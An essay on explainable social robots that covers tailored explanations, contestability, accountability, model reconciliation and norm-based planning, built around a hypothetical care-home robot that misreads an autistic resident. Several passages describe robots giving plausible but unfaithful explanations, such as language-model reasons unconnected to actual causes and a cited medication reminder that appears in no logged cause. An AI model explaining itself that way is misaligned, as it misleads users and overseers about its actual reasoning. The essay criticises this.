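# Explanations that robots give their users: alignment, contestability and accountability

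## What robots explain and what people may need from it

Explainable robotics is the study of robots that give people reasons for what they do. A robot may give these reasons in speech, on-screen text, pictures or gestures. The field is part of explainable AI, the wider effort to make opaque software understandable to the people who use it or are affected by its results.

Older robots mostly ran on hand-written rules, or on models trained for one narrow task with data from a small group of similar people, so their designers knew fairly well what the robots might do and what would need explaining. Many newer robots run on a foundation model, a large model (such as a language or vision-language model) that is trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability* (Doğan, Markelius and Gunes, 2026) cites examples of such robots in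 wellbeing coaching, special education, museums and the homes of older adults. Because these models can phrase the same reason in many ways, designers have become interested in tailored explanations, whose content, detail, form or timing they fit to a particular user or group.

In a hypothetical case, a care home runs a robot of this kind in its dining room. The robot approaches a resident who is having trouble cutting her food. She looks away from it, the model classifies her averted gaze as discomfort, and the robot leaves, saying, "I am giving you space because you seemed uncomfortable." The resident, who is autistic, was comfortable and wanted help.

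Only the sentence in the dining-room example comes from the literature. Doğan and colleagues use it to illustrate a general worry that robots may misread neurodivergent people. Their concern is that foundation models learn mostly from neurotypical behaviour, so a robot may treat an unfamiliar gaze, tone of voice or turn of phrase as a sign that something is wrong, and may then repeat the mistake in a considerately worded explanation. In the dining room, the mistake is in the user model, the robot's stored or inferred picture of what a person knows, wants, feels or can do.

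### Who asks what

People may want a robot to explain an action (why it left the table), a refusal (why it would not bring a second dessert), a failure (why it dropped the cup) or a priority between people (why it served the next table first). In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) want robots to explain failures when they occur and to warn of likely problems beforehand.

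*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) reports a still wider range of questions. It collected 1,893 of them from 100 people who had watched short videos, or read short reports, of robots doing housework. Questions about what exactly the robot did, and how, made up 21.4% of the total, and why-questions made up 9.8%. The participants also rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5. Questions about what might go wrong and how the robot would handle it rated highest, at an estimated 4.01, and why-questions rated second to last, at 3.58. Some why-questions read more like complaints than requests for information, such as one participant's question about why the robot had thrown away the milk without checking first. But the participants were onlookers with nothing at stake, and the researchers invited them to put their questions to the robot,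 so the data don't show what someone whom a robot has actually let down would ask, or whom she would want to ask.

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft engineering standard for transparency that distinguishes five audiences: end users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each audience has its own transparency scale from 0 to 5, because what satisfies one may be useless to another. The paper's example of an end user is a vulnerable person who might ask her care robot what it would do if she fell. If she did fall, an investigator would want to know the events leading up to it and, ideally, the details of the robot's internal decision process.

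In the invented case, the man across the table who watched the robot leave is a bystander. A care worker nearby has to work out whether to go over, and an inspector may ask about the incident three weeks later. An affected person is anyone a robot's behaviour affects, including bystanders who never chose to use it. The deployer is the organisation that puts the robot to use, here the care home.

### A correction, a reversal, someone who answers

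Doğan and colleagues write that tailored explanations can support alignment, contestability and accountability. These three require quite different things, and an explanation that provides one may do nothing for the others.

Alignment here means the match between what a robot does and what the people it serves want or would accept. If that is the resident's concern, she needs to change the robot's behaviour. She tells it that looking away doesn't mean "go", the robot updates its user model, and the next day it stays, without anyone having to admit a fault. The robot's explanation is useful if it is true, because she can learn from it which assumption to correct.

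Contestability is the ability of an affected person to challenge what a system did and have it reviewed and, where wrong, reversed or repaired. The person needs grounds for the challenge and a channel through which to bring it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed submissions to a public consultation on Australia's AI ethics framework. The submissions called for an accessible process that notifies people of a decision and gives them an explanation from which they can draw grounds. The robot's sentence in the dining room meets some of these demands. It tells the resident that software passed a judgement on her feelings, which she might never have learned if the robot had left in silence. It also gives her a ground for a challenge, namely that the judgement was wrong. But it doesn't give her a channel. She can tell the robot that it made a mistake, but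 that isn't enough unless somebody has a duty to review what she says.

Accountability takes longer to set out, partly because people use the word for almost anything they approve of in an institution. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a scholar of public administration who was writing about the European Union, proposed a narrow definition. Accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation whose conduct is at issue; the forum is whoever can call the actor to account, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The relation then runs through several steps:

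1. The actor has an obligation, formal or informal, to inform the forum about its conduct, and where something has gone wrong this usually means explaining and justifying it.
2. The forum can question the actor, both about whether the information is adequate and about whether the conduct was legitimate.
3. The forum can pass judgement.
4. The actor may face consequences, from a fine or disciplinary measure to bad publicity.

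Bovens admits that scholars disagree about the last step. He includes it because the possibility of consequences, even if nobody imposes them, distinguishes being held to account from merely giving information. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for instance, often has no power to punish but can expose a failure and leave others to apply pressure. By the same reasoning, transparency is not enough for accountability, because an organisation can publish everything it has without any particular body examining it. In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, which is what we mean when we praise an official for being accountable.

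The robot's sentence completes only the first of these steps, which is to give someone a reason. The resident may be able to ask a follow-up question and will certainly form a judgement, but nobody is obliged to respond to it, and no one can fine the robot or damage its career. Accountability requires an actor responsible for the robot, presumably the care home to begin with, and a forum to which that actor answers, perhaps an inspectorate or a court. A residents' council might also serve, though Bovens notes that forums of clients and citizens often lack the power to judge and sanction.

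Identifying the actor is difficult. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders can't tell who should answer for it. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Bovens had public bodies in mind, where the organisation itself is usually easy to identify. With the robot, even the organisation is unclear, because a care worker sent it to the table, the home bought it, a manufacturer chose the rule about discomfort, and another company trained the foundation model. Tracing responsibility among them soon raises structural questions about who sets the rules, supplies the data, profits and bears the harm, rather than whether one act of the robot was right.

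Either need can be met without the other. The robot might accept the resident's correction immediately, while nobody is held accountable for the months in which it avoided other autistic residents. Or an inspector might penalise the home while the robot continues to leave her table every lunchtime.

### Advice on how to behave is not a review

Recourse is easy to confuse with contestability. It is advice on what a person could change to get a different result next time. The standard examples come from lending and hiring, where an applicant might be advised to pay off a debt or do another internship. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish the two by their assumptions. Recourse assumes that the decision is valid, while contestability presumes that it may be wrong.

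In the dining room, a recourse explanation might be "If you look at me, I will stay." This is clear, friendly and possibly accurate. But it requires an autistic woman to make eye contact to get her food cut, and it does not change how the robot interprets her behaviour. A designer who counts this as a success because the resident now knows how to get what she wants has shifted the burden of the robot's error onto her, the person it harmed.

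Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add justification, meaning the case for using a system at all. Justification concerns everyone the system might affect and rests on evidence such as its overall track record and its fairness across groups. Experts produce this evidence, and developers and the authorities that use the system bear the burden of proof. Contestability concerns one decision about one person, who has to detect the error herself. Even if the care home showed that its robot reads discomfort correctly in most residents, this resident would still have a good complaint. If she won, that would not settle whether the home should use a discomfort detector.

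The same authors distinguish two standards of evidence: enough to trigger a review of a decision, and enough to overturn it. Their definition uses the lower standard, which seems right for a care home too, because the resident's word that she was comfortable ought to be enough to prompt a review.

They also point out that recourse assumes a cooperative setting, while contestability assumes an adversarial one. Someone who asks for advice trusts the decision and the explanation, but someone who contests a decision faces an institution that may not want her to find the mistake.

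### When the explanation is what's wrong

The robot's explanation may not be true. An explanation is faithful if it names what caused the behaviour, rather than only sounding plausible. Suppose the robot left because it was scheduled to go to another table, and a language model then composed a kind-sounding reason from the camera image. The resident could spend weeks correcting the robot's picture of her feelings with no effect, because that picture never influenced its behaviour.

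*Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) argues that a social robot's explanations must be accurate about the causes of an act, the purposes it served and the norms that justified it. "I am giving you space because you seemed uncomfortable" names a cause (the robot's software classified the resident as uncomfortable) and a purpose (giving her space), and it relies on an unstated norm that one leaves uncomfortable people alone. The resident can dispute the norm without technical knowledge, because she might have wanted help even if she was uncomfortable. She is also the best authority on how she felt. But the word "seemed" makes the stated cause a claim about the robot's inference, on which she has no special authority. To challenge that claim, she needs a record of what happened inside the machine.

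Contesting the robot's behaviour is therefore separate from contesting its explanation, and the two require different evidence. The second is easy to overlook, because people tend to stop asking questions once they hear a plausible reason. A plausible reason can also mislead other people. If the care worker hears the explanation, takes it as advice and keeps her distance as well, this is inappropriate compliance, which means accepting a system's advice when the advice is wrong.

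### How a robot's act differs from a loan decision

Most work on contestability concerns administrative decisions, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. There is one applicant, one outcome, a file with the data used, and usually some time to object. If the refusal was wrong, the bank can reverse it and pay out the loan. For simplicity, Huang and Grote consider only cases in which software makes the decision and no human has the final say.

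Very little of this carries over to the dining room. The robot left in a few seconds, before the resident could frame an objection. There may be dozens of such acts in a day, most of them too small for anyone to lodge a complaint about, although together they could mean that one woman regularly gets less help than her neighbours. The act is also physical, so a review cannot undo it, whether the robot has left a table or knocked someone over. The harm can only be repaired, for example by sending the robot back, having a person apologise, treating an injury or correcting the user model. Huang and Grote's definition leaves some room for this, since they count review, correction and a rerun of the procedure among the remedies.

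A lender has the application on file, whereas a robot may keep no record that shows why it turned left. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that without logs of what the robot did, a language model may make up answers to users' questions. Winfield and colleagues consider something like an aircraft's flight recorder essential for autonomous systems. In a care home, such a recorder raises a privacy problem, because the footage that would prove a resident's case also shows her and everyone near her, including at meals.

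Finally, a robot often affects several people at once. If it left the resident to help a man who was choking, her complaint looks quite different, and a rule that made it stay with her might have harmed him. Even with only two parties, it can be unclear who caused what. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes a handover between a robot and a person that was deliberately staged to fail with no party clearly to blame, in order to study liability. Such ambiguity would be common in a real dining room.

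### Four positions

People who write about these problems disagree about where the remedy lies, and their views fall roughly into four positions:

- Doğan and colleagues hold that designers should fit explanations to each user and context, which can support alignment, contestability and accountability even though it cannot resolve the structural problems.
- A second view, which builds on the demand for accuracy in Arnold and colleagues, is that a robot should state the causes, purposes and norms behind its acts truthfully and accept correction on them.
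- Freiesleben and colleagues, together with Huang and Grote, hold that a person who wants to challenge a decision needs evidence of error and a procedure that acts on it, which the usual explanations do not supply.
- Critics of the institutions behind robots hold that the main ethical problems lie in who controls the technology and who bears its harms, so that no explanation from a robot, however well fitted or truthful, can settle them.

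## The case for fitting explanations to each user

A robot in a care home may have to explain the same action to a resident with poor eyesight, a busy nurse and a visiting grandchild. Doğan and colleagues argue that no single explanation can serve all of them, and want designers of social robots to make tailored explanations a core aim. A child with a developmental language disorder may struggle to follow a long spoken explanation but easily understand a picture, which wouldn't help someone who can't see it. A gesture that is clear in one culture may be ambiguous or inappropriate in another.

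Even a plain, standard explanation is fitted to someone, because whoever chooses its words, length and channel has some listener in mind. That listener most likely resembles the designers or the people in the training data. A designer who gives everyone the same explanation therefore favours users like that listener and leaves the rest to cope.

### Three challenges

Doğan and colleagues name three challenges that foundation models raise. One is bias from pre-training, as in the earlier example of the resident in the dining room. Another is that current systems still tend to give everyone the same fluent but superficial explanation, whatever the listener's background, abilities or idea of how the robot works.

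The remaining challenge is that users can't see what the robot has adapted or why, and tailoring its explanations makes this worse. Suppose the care-home robot speaks to the resident in very short sentences because its software has grouped her with users who have dementia. She now needs to know both why it left her table and why it talks to her like that. In *Personalising Explanations and Explaining Personalisation*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà suggest answering such questions with counterfactuals, which state what the robot would have done if its user model had been different. In their example, a user asks why the robot recommends exercise now and not in the evening. It answers that it believes she prefers mornings and would otherwise have suggested the evening. It can also explain that it believes this because she seems happier when she exercises in the morning, which gives her something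 specific to disagree with.

### Four recommendations

Doğan and colleagues recommend that robots choose and combine speech, text, pictures and gestures to suit the user, the task and the cultural setting. They also want users to help design the explanations and to have a say in what the robot adapts and how it tells them about those changes. Otherwise the robot depends on designers' guesses about what users find overwhelming or patronising.

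Their other two recommendations concern data. Training a separate model for each person is often impractical, since a school robot may move between many classrooms and a wellbeing robot may see each patient briefly and rarely. They therefore propose layered adaptation, in which designers start from what worked for similar users, adjust the model lightly for groups of people (by age, access needs or cultural background, for example), and refine it further as interactions supply more data. They also recommend that designers work with underrepresented users to build small, curated datasets rather than rely on ever larger collections from the internet.

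In the dining room, the clusters look like the weak point. The obvious cluster for the resident is "older adult", but knowing her age doesn't help anyone interpret her gaze. A cluster for autistic users might suit her better, but autistic people also differ in their gaze, and the robot could put her there only if somebody disclosed her diagnosis or the software inferred it. A small, fair dataset of explanations also doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. It might improve how the robot talks about leaving while the underlying large model still treats an averted gaze as a sign of discomfort.

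Doğan and colleagues illustrate their argument with a robot that runs on a language model and supports people with diverse needs in schools, care homes and clinics. They report no experiment, and they accept that explanation design alone cannot resolve the structural part of the problem.

### From a question to a tailored answer

Tailoring takes roughly five steps. In the dining room they might go like this:

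1. The robot detects a need for an explanation, either because the resident asks or because its software flags the departure as surprising. It also has to work out what she is asking. "Why did you leave?" usually carries an unstated contrast, such as "instead of helping me".
2. It estimates from its user model what she already knows, what she wants and what she can follow.
3. It chooses the content, the level of detail, the channel and the moment. A technician may want the camera reading that triggered the departure, while the resident may want only the conclusion that the software drew from it.
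4. It checks whether she has understood, for instance by asking her how she would call it back.
5. It updates the user model with what she has learned and whatever she has corrected.

*Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025) focuses on estimating what the user knows. The system keeps a list of short statements for each user, such as "The robot cannot reach all objects on the table", with the date the user last heard each one. When the user asks something, the system looks for statements close in meaning to the answer it is about to give. It then estimates the chance that the user still remembers each one, using the forgetting curve P = e^(−λt), where t is the time since the user last heard the statement and λ sets how fast memory fades. If λ is set so that the chance is 90% after a week, it falls to about 64% after thirty days.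 Depending on this estimate, a language model gives anything from a full explanation to a one-sentence summary.

The researchers tested three versions on simulated questions to a kitchen robot and a hospital patrol robot. The best version writes a full explanation, uses it to search the memory, and then shortens it. With a medium threshold for how close a match must be, it shortened explanations of familiar topics by 39% after a week and 26% after a month. It shortened explanations of new topics by only about 3% and 4%, which is right because the simulated user had never heard them. A version that fed the whole memory to the language model shortened explanations of new topics by 65% after a week, withholding detail when users needed it most.

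No real person learned or forgot anything in these tests. The system also skips the fourth step, because it assumes users learn every idea it explains. If a nurse nods and walks off, the system records that she understood and gives her a shorter explanation next time. Gebellí and colleagues leave it to future work to compare the contents of the memory with what users have actually learned.

*Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (2025) describes a system that adapts the content and wording of a robot's answers to the person asking. The robot keeps a log of causes and effects. For example, an entry might record that it offered Jose the menu because it had detected him, he had not yet ordered and it was not time for his therapy. A classifier identifies which event a question is about and predicts from the wording whether the speaker is a resident, a family member or a technician.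 A language model then rewrites the logged causes for that role. Half of the classifier's training questions came from people who had interacted with a robot in a retirement home in Málaga.

Thirty participants, most of them staff in a university electronics department, read explanations on a screen and chose the best one for an assumed role. In 72% of their choices, they picked the version that combined the causes, the role and the original question. They also wrote 90 questions of their own in the three roles, and the classifier identified the role correctly for 76 of them. These results do not show that real residents would understand the robot better. Participants may also like an explanation for reasons other than its accuracy. When the robot had to tell a relative why it was moving around, 26 of the 30 preferred a version that mentioned reminding her father about his medication, although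 none of the logged causes concerned medication. Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed eight studies on people and robots reading each other's mental states and found none that examined whether explanations matched the robot's internal reasoning.

### Explanation as a correction

Gebellí and colleagues draw on a formal idea called model reconciliation, which *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced. The idea is that a robot's plan puzzles people when their model of the task differs from the robot's, so the robot should explain the difference. The paper's example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. The tucking looks pointless to someone who doesn't know this, but the robot can explain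 it with a single correction, that driving requires a tucked arm.

Let Mᴿ be the robot's model and Mᴴ the person's. Let C(π, M) be the cost of a plan π in a model M, and C*(M) the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The robot picks a plan π* that has the lowest cost in its own model, so C(π*, Mᴿ) = C*(Mᴿ). It needs to explain itself when another plan has a lower cost in the person's model, that is, when C(π*, Mᴴ) > C*(Mᴴ). An explanation is a set of changes to Mᴴ, all consistent with Mᴿ, that produces a new model M′ in which π* looks better than before. It is complete if C(π*, M′) = C*(M′), so that no other plan looks better to the person. The robot searches for the smallest complete explanation.

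Suppose the care-home robot has to fetch the resident's lunch from the kitchen. It can take the corridor, the lounge or a service passage, and it rates each route by travel time in seconds.

| Route | Robot's model | Resident's model | Resident's model after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| Lounge | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Service passage | 100 | 55 | 55 |

The robot goes through the lounge. This looks like a mistake to the resident, because in her model the lounge takes 50 seconds and the corridor takes 30. Her model differs from the robot's on all three figures, but the robot doesn't have to list them all. It can say, "The corridor takes 90 seconds at lunchtime because of the trolleys." Once she corrects that figure, the lounge is the quickest route in her model too. No other single correction would work, because the corridor would stay at 30 seconds and still look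 quickest.

But this explanation stops working if the resident later times the lounge and finds that it takes 60 seconds. The service passage, at 55, will then look faster, and the robot's choice will puzzle her again. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no later correction of the remaining differences can invalidate it. Here the smallest monotonic explanation corrects her times for both the corridor and the passage. The lounge then looks fastest to her whether she thinks it takes 50 seconds or 60.

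They tested the method only by computation, on three standard planning domains. They created the "human" model by randomly deleting parts of the robot's, then measured the length of the explanations and the search time. In some domains the smallest explanation was about a fifth of the full list of differences. But in one block-stacking problem the search took 18 seconds when the models had three differences and nearly two hours when they had ten. They also assumed that the robot has a complete copy of the person's model and that the person can plan as well as the robot. Even a perfect search might not settle which explanation to give. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that there can be several smallest sets of corrections and that people value formally equivalent ones differently, which is itself a reason to tailor explanations to each user.

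### What if the robot's costs are wrong?

The method never checks whether the figure of 90 seconds is correct. It allows only changes that make the resident's model match the robot's more closely. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) lists as the first assumption of model reconciliation that the agent's model is correct. If the kitchen staff moved the trolleys elsewhere last month and the corridor now takes 30 seconds, the robot has persuaded the resident to give up a true belief, and its explanation still counts as complete. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a dialogue of this kind for tasks that are impossible in the agent's model. The person proposes a plan, the agent refutes it, and she updates her model and proposes another, until she has no more plans to propose.

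Costs can also express what matters to someone. The resident may consider the lounge a bad route because people nap there, while the robot's costs include only travel time. She has made no mistake, but the method still treats the difference as something to correct in her model. The same could happen when the robot leaves her table. It could explain that it interprets an averted gaze as discomfort and assigns a high cost to staying near an uncomfortable person. Leaving would then be the best plan in her corrected model, and she would understand why the robot left, but her food would still not be cut up.

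A defender can reply that understanding the robot's costs doesn't mean accepting them. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), the model that needs correcting is the person's estimate of the robot's model, so the resident can learn how the robot weighs things and still object. I think this reply works for values, because she can understand the robot's view and keep her own. It works less well for facts, because if she can't time the corridor herself, she will probably believe the 90-second figure.

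The better reply is to let the user correct the robot as well. Chakraborti and colleagues mention in one sentence that the person may accept the explanation or negotiate, for example to change the robot's model, but their algorithms don't support this. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) built a system that does, for a robot arm on a wheelchair, in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*. If the user asks why the arm can't open a drawer, and the robot explains that its model lists the drawer as already open, she can answer, "But the drawer is actually closed!", and the system overwrites the entry. The system doesn't need a full model of the user, because a language model infers the disagreement from her question and the robot's records.

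In simulation, the researchers ran 40 episodes three times each. The system correctly explained every case of a missing object and 79% of the cases in which the robot was wrong about the state of something or lacked a condition for acting. Many failures came from odd labels, such as a kitchen cabinet stored under its IKEA product name. Adding a small dictionary of such terms raised the 79% to 92%. The experimenters operated the real robot themselves, so the system still needs a study with users. It also lets the user correct only particular facts about the scene, and leaves mismatched goals to future work. With this design, the resident could perhaps overwrite "uncomfortable", but she couldn't change the rule that the robot leaves uncomfortable people alone.

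*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a way for explanations to take a user's values into account. The user asks a contrastive question, and the planner treats it as an extra constraint. If the resident asks why the robot didn't avoid the lounge, the planner finds the best route that avoids it, which is the corridor and takes 90 seconds. She learns that leaving the nappers undisturbed would add half a minute and can judge whether that is worth it, though she still has to trust the times the robot gives her.

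### When to say less

Explanations take time and attention, and Doğan and colleagues accept that people often don't need them. Explanations may add little for simple tasks, and in sensitive settings such as mental health they can overload, distract or upset people. An elaborate, well-fitted explanation can also make a robot seem more competent than it is. Doğan and colleagues therefore want robots to be able to give minimal explanations, or to explain only when asked. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, add that wordy explanations from language models can disrupt a conversation, especially in a group, and that a robot can often use movement to show what it intends.

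The robot's user model may be wrong, and the robot uses that same model to decide how much to explain. Doğan and colleagues suggest that elaborate explanations may work less well for people who are upset. If a robot follows this advice and has misread the resident as uncomfortable, it will give her a shorter explanation when she needs the detail to find its mistake.

Explanation on demand is limited too, because people can ask only about what they notice. The resident saw the robot leave. If it had never come to her table, because its user model recorded that she dislikes company, she might not have known there was anything to ask about. Explanation on demand also favours people who find it easy to ask, and many people in a care home don't. A sensible compromise would be to keep explanations short by default, give everyone a simple, well-known way to get the full account, and have the robot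 volunteer a reason whenever it withholds help because of a judgement about the person.

### What a user model costs in privacy

A robot that tailors its explanations over months needs a memory of each user. The memory that Gebellí and colleagues built holds only what each person has heard about the robot, but the robot still has to recognise who is speaking. The researchers assume that a separate, privacy-aware system does this.

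*Personalised Explainable Robots Using LLMs*, by Gebellí, Hriscu and colleagues, describes an earlier design that stores much more data: every question and answer with its time, a summary of the robot's activity in the five minutes before, and the person's use of the robot's app. The team tested it with simulated questions on two months of logs from a robot that patrols a geriatric hospital. Each nurse had her own app account, so the logs also showed who had responded to each alarm. In one simulated case, the system detected that a user had been away for over a month and gave her a fuller explanation when she returned. This is helpful, but a manager could use the same records to monitor staff. The hospital's ethics committee approved the study and the participants consented, but a care home that buys such a robot may not seek approval or consent.

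Explanations can themselves reveal private information. All thirty participants in *Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* preferred that a relative asking about her father's menu get an answer mentioning that he had just finished therapy. But the system infers the speaker's role from the wording of the question, so anyone who said "my father" might get that answer. The researchers suggest identity cards or badges as a safeguard, and warn that a robot should not speak about a resident's cognitive or physical fitness in front of others. Love and colleagues propose that only certain users should get explanations that involve protected information. This would protect the father's privacy, but some people would get an incomplete explanation.

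When a robot explains something to one person and a bystander is listening, Gebellí and colleagues want the robot to record that the bystander has heard the explanation too. This would avoid some repetition, but the robot would also keep notes on people who had never asked it anything.

How much tailoring intrudes on privacy depends on what the user model contains. An inferred diagnosis or a history of moods is intrusive, could do harm if it leaked, and may be wrong. A correction supplied by the user is much safer. To serve the resident better, the robot needs a note that she may look away when she wants help, not a record that she is autistic. She could dictate, inspect and delete the note herself.

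## The case for robots that state their norms and accept correction

A note the resident dictates would correct what the robot believes about her, but the robot would still follow its rule of leaving uncomfortable people alone. On the second view, an explanation helps align a robot with the people around it only if the robot states the norms and goals it acts on and the listener can change them. A norm here is a rule that people follow and expect others to follow.

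### Why a plausible interpretation isn't enough

Arnold and colleagues distinguish explanation from interpretability, by which AI researchers usually mean a readable approximation of what an opaque system did. Such an approximation may predict the system's behavior well without identifying its cause. In an example they borrow from the philosophy of science, anyone who knows the angle of the sun can work out a flagpole's height from its shadow, but the shadow doesn't cause the height. Similarly, the robot might leave whenever the resident looks away, even though her gaze isn't the reason.

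Unlike a chess program, which only has to win, a robot among people needs to explain its actions, partly because the right correction depends on what went wrong. If it drops a cup because its gripper slipped, someone should repair the gripper, but if it misheard an order, someone should correct what it heard.

Norms matter for a similar reason. In Pittsburgh, a delivery robot waiting for a crossing light blocked the dropped kerb that a student in a wheelchair needed, leaving her stuck in the street. The designers promised to change the robot's map. Arnold and colleagues point out that if a robot has no concept of blocking someone, or of being asked to move, designers can fix such faults only afterwards, which may be too late.

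They also warn against robots that talk about norms they don't have. They consider it manipulative for a robot to say "I'm just trying to help" if nothing in its software represents helping. "I am giving you space" could likewise be called manipulative unless a rule about giving people space guided the robot.

### A robot that can list its rules

Their own robot avoids this problem because its designers write its rules out in a formal language, the Violation Enumeration Language. The language builds on temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually") to ordinary logic. In the running example, the robot goes shopping with enough money for either a pair of glasses or a watch. It has two rules:

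- ∀x. F(holding(x) ∧ leftStore): leave the store holding every object.
- ∀x. G¬(holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x) ∧ leftStore): never leave holding something you haven't bought.

The planner counts violations object by object. Each rule has a priority and a weight, and one violation of a higher-priority rule outweighs any number of violations of a lower-priority rule. Between rules of equal priority, the planner chooses kᵢ violations of rule i over kⱼ violations of rule j if kᵢwᵢ < kⱼwⱼ, where w is a rule's weight. The ban on shoplifting has the higher priority here, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch.

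Suppose the care-home robot has two rules of equal priority. It must help anyone who has trouble eating (weight 2), and it must not stay beside anyone who is uncomfortable (weight 3). Once its software classifies the resident as uncomfortable, staying would break the rule with weight 3 and leaving would break the rule with weight 2, so the robot leaves.

When someone asks the robot why something happened, it first checks that it did happen, and then whether another outcome was possible. If so, it computes the best course of action with a different outcome and compares the rule violations with those of what it actually did. If asked why it didn't leave the store with everything, it answers that it could have, but only by breaking more important rules. If asked further, it explains how it would have done so, which rule it would have broken and why that would have been worse. The planner used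 the same comparison to choose the original action, so the answer reflects the actual decision.

The user can also change the rules. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes commands for doing this. "You must" adds a rule and "you may" removes a prohibition. "Suppose you didn't have to" lets the user try out a change, and "make it so" adopts it. The resident could say, "Suppose you didn't have to leave people who are uncomfortable," and ask what the robot would have done. If it answered that it would have stayed and cut up her food, she could adopt the change knowing how the robot would act.

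Both papers illustrate the system with sample dialogues instead of testing it with users, who would have to phrase their requests in fairly specific ways. The planner also assumes that the robot perceives the world completely and correctly. That is a serious gap in the dining room, where the robot was wrong about whether the resident was uncomfortable, and the resident needs to be able to correct both facts and rules. The wheelchair arm that Besch and colleagues built has the opposite gap, since its user can correct a fact but not a rule.

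### "Why did you leave rather than stay?"

A listener may also want to question the ethics of a whole plan. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, extended contrastive questions, like the resident's question about avoiding the lounge, to ethics. The user names an ethical principle as well as an alternative, and the system reports how the original plan and the new one compare under that principle. It can apply three principles:

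- Deontology permits a plan if none of its actions is inherently bad.
- Utilitarianism permits a plan if it ends in one of the best states that the robot could reach.
- The do-no-harm principle permits a plan if none of its actions causes a bad outcome.

The paper's example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever and diverts it towards one other person. The model assigns −5 to the deaths of the five and +5 to their survival, and −1 to the one person's death and +1 to their survival. Doing nothing therefore scores −5 + 1 = −4, and pulling the lever scores 5 − 1 = 4. Utilitarianism permits only pulling the lever, while the do-no-harm principle permits only doing nothing, because pulling the lever would cause a death. Deontology permits both, since the model counts neither action as inherently bad.

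In the dining room, the resident might ask why the robot left instead of cutting her food. Under the do-no-harm principle, staying is impermissible if the model predicts that it will distress her. Leaving is permissible because her food was already uncut and the robot did not cause that. By this reasoning, the robot could leave anyone who needed help, as long as it had not caused the need. The explanation would let her see this and object to the principle itself. Under utilitarianism, the answer would depend on the values someone had assigned to avoiding her distress and to helping her eat lunch.

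Krarup and colleagues tested the explanations on 300 people recruited online and analysed the answers of 245, after excluding those who took less than three minutes or more than thirty. Participants read a robot's judgement on the lever, with a reason based on one of the three principles. Some reasons covered only pulling the lever, while others also covered the alternative. Participants then predicted how the robot would judge a different case, in which a man could stop the trolley only by pushing someone off a bridge.

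Participants who had read the utilitarian reason were significantly more likely than the others to expect the robot to approve of pushing. The robot had also permitted pulling the lever on deontological grounds, so these participants must have applied its reason to the new case rather than relying on its verdict alone. The contrastive reasons tended to have a larger effect, but the difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because people supply the contrast themselves.

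This earlier study used two famous dilemmas and gave the robot's reasons in a sentence or two. Nobody in the study questioned the robot or asked for a new plan. The results suggest that people can learn a robot's principle from a brief explanation, but they don't show whether people can correct a robot through contrastive dialogue.

### Experiments in which both sides explain

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) did test correction by users. The researchers argue that most explainable systems help the user understand a fixed machine, but the user's replies rarely affect its decisions. In their game, a participant commanded three robot scouts that had to cross a map with hidden bombs. The scouts had four competing goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting gold. The researchers assigned each participant a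 weighting of these goals but didn't give it to the scouts, which began by weighting each goal at 25%.

In each round, every scout proposed a move and the participant accepted or rejected it. The software assumed that people tend to accept proposals that serve their goals, and that a cooperative person chooses whichever of the eight possible combinations of yes and no will teach the scouts most. It could therefore learn from the answers a participant did not give as well as from those she did.

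After removing outliers, the researchers analyzed data from 135 students in three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposals, another also saw a brief reason for each, and the third saw a full explanation of each proposal's expected benefits and drawbacks and of how the scouts' estimate of the weighting was changing. All the scouts used the same learning method, so any difference in what they learned had to come from the participants' feedback.

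The researchers compared the scouts' final ranking of the goals with the assigned one, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. Ignoring ties, this means the scouts ordered about 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs of goals correctly. Participants who saw explanations also became better at estimating the scouts' current weighting, while those who saw only proposals did not.

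This is good evidence that people correct a robot better when it tells them what it thinks their goals are. More detail didn't clearly help the scouts, since the difference between 0.4 and 0.5 was not significant. Full explanations gave people the most accurate view of the scouts' weighting, but those games averaged about 32 minutes, compared with 23 for brief explanations. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants could see their goals as percentages, whereas a care-home resident would have to work out what she wanted and put it into words.

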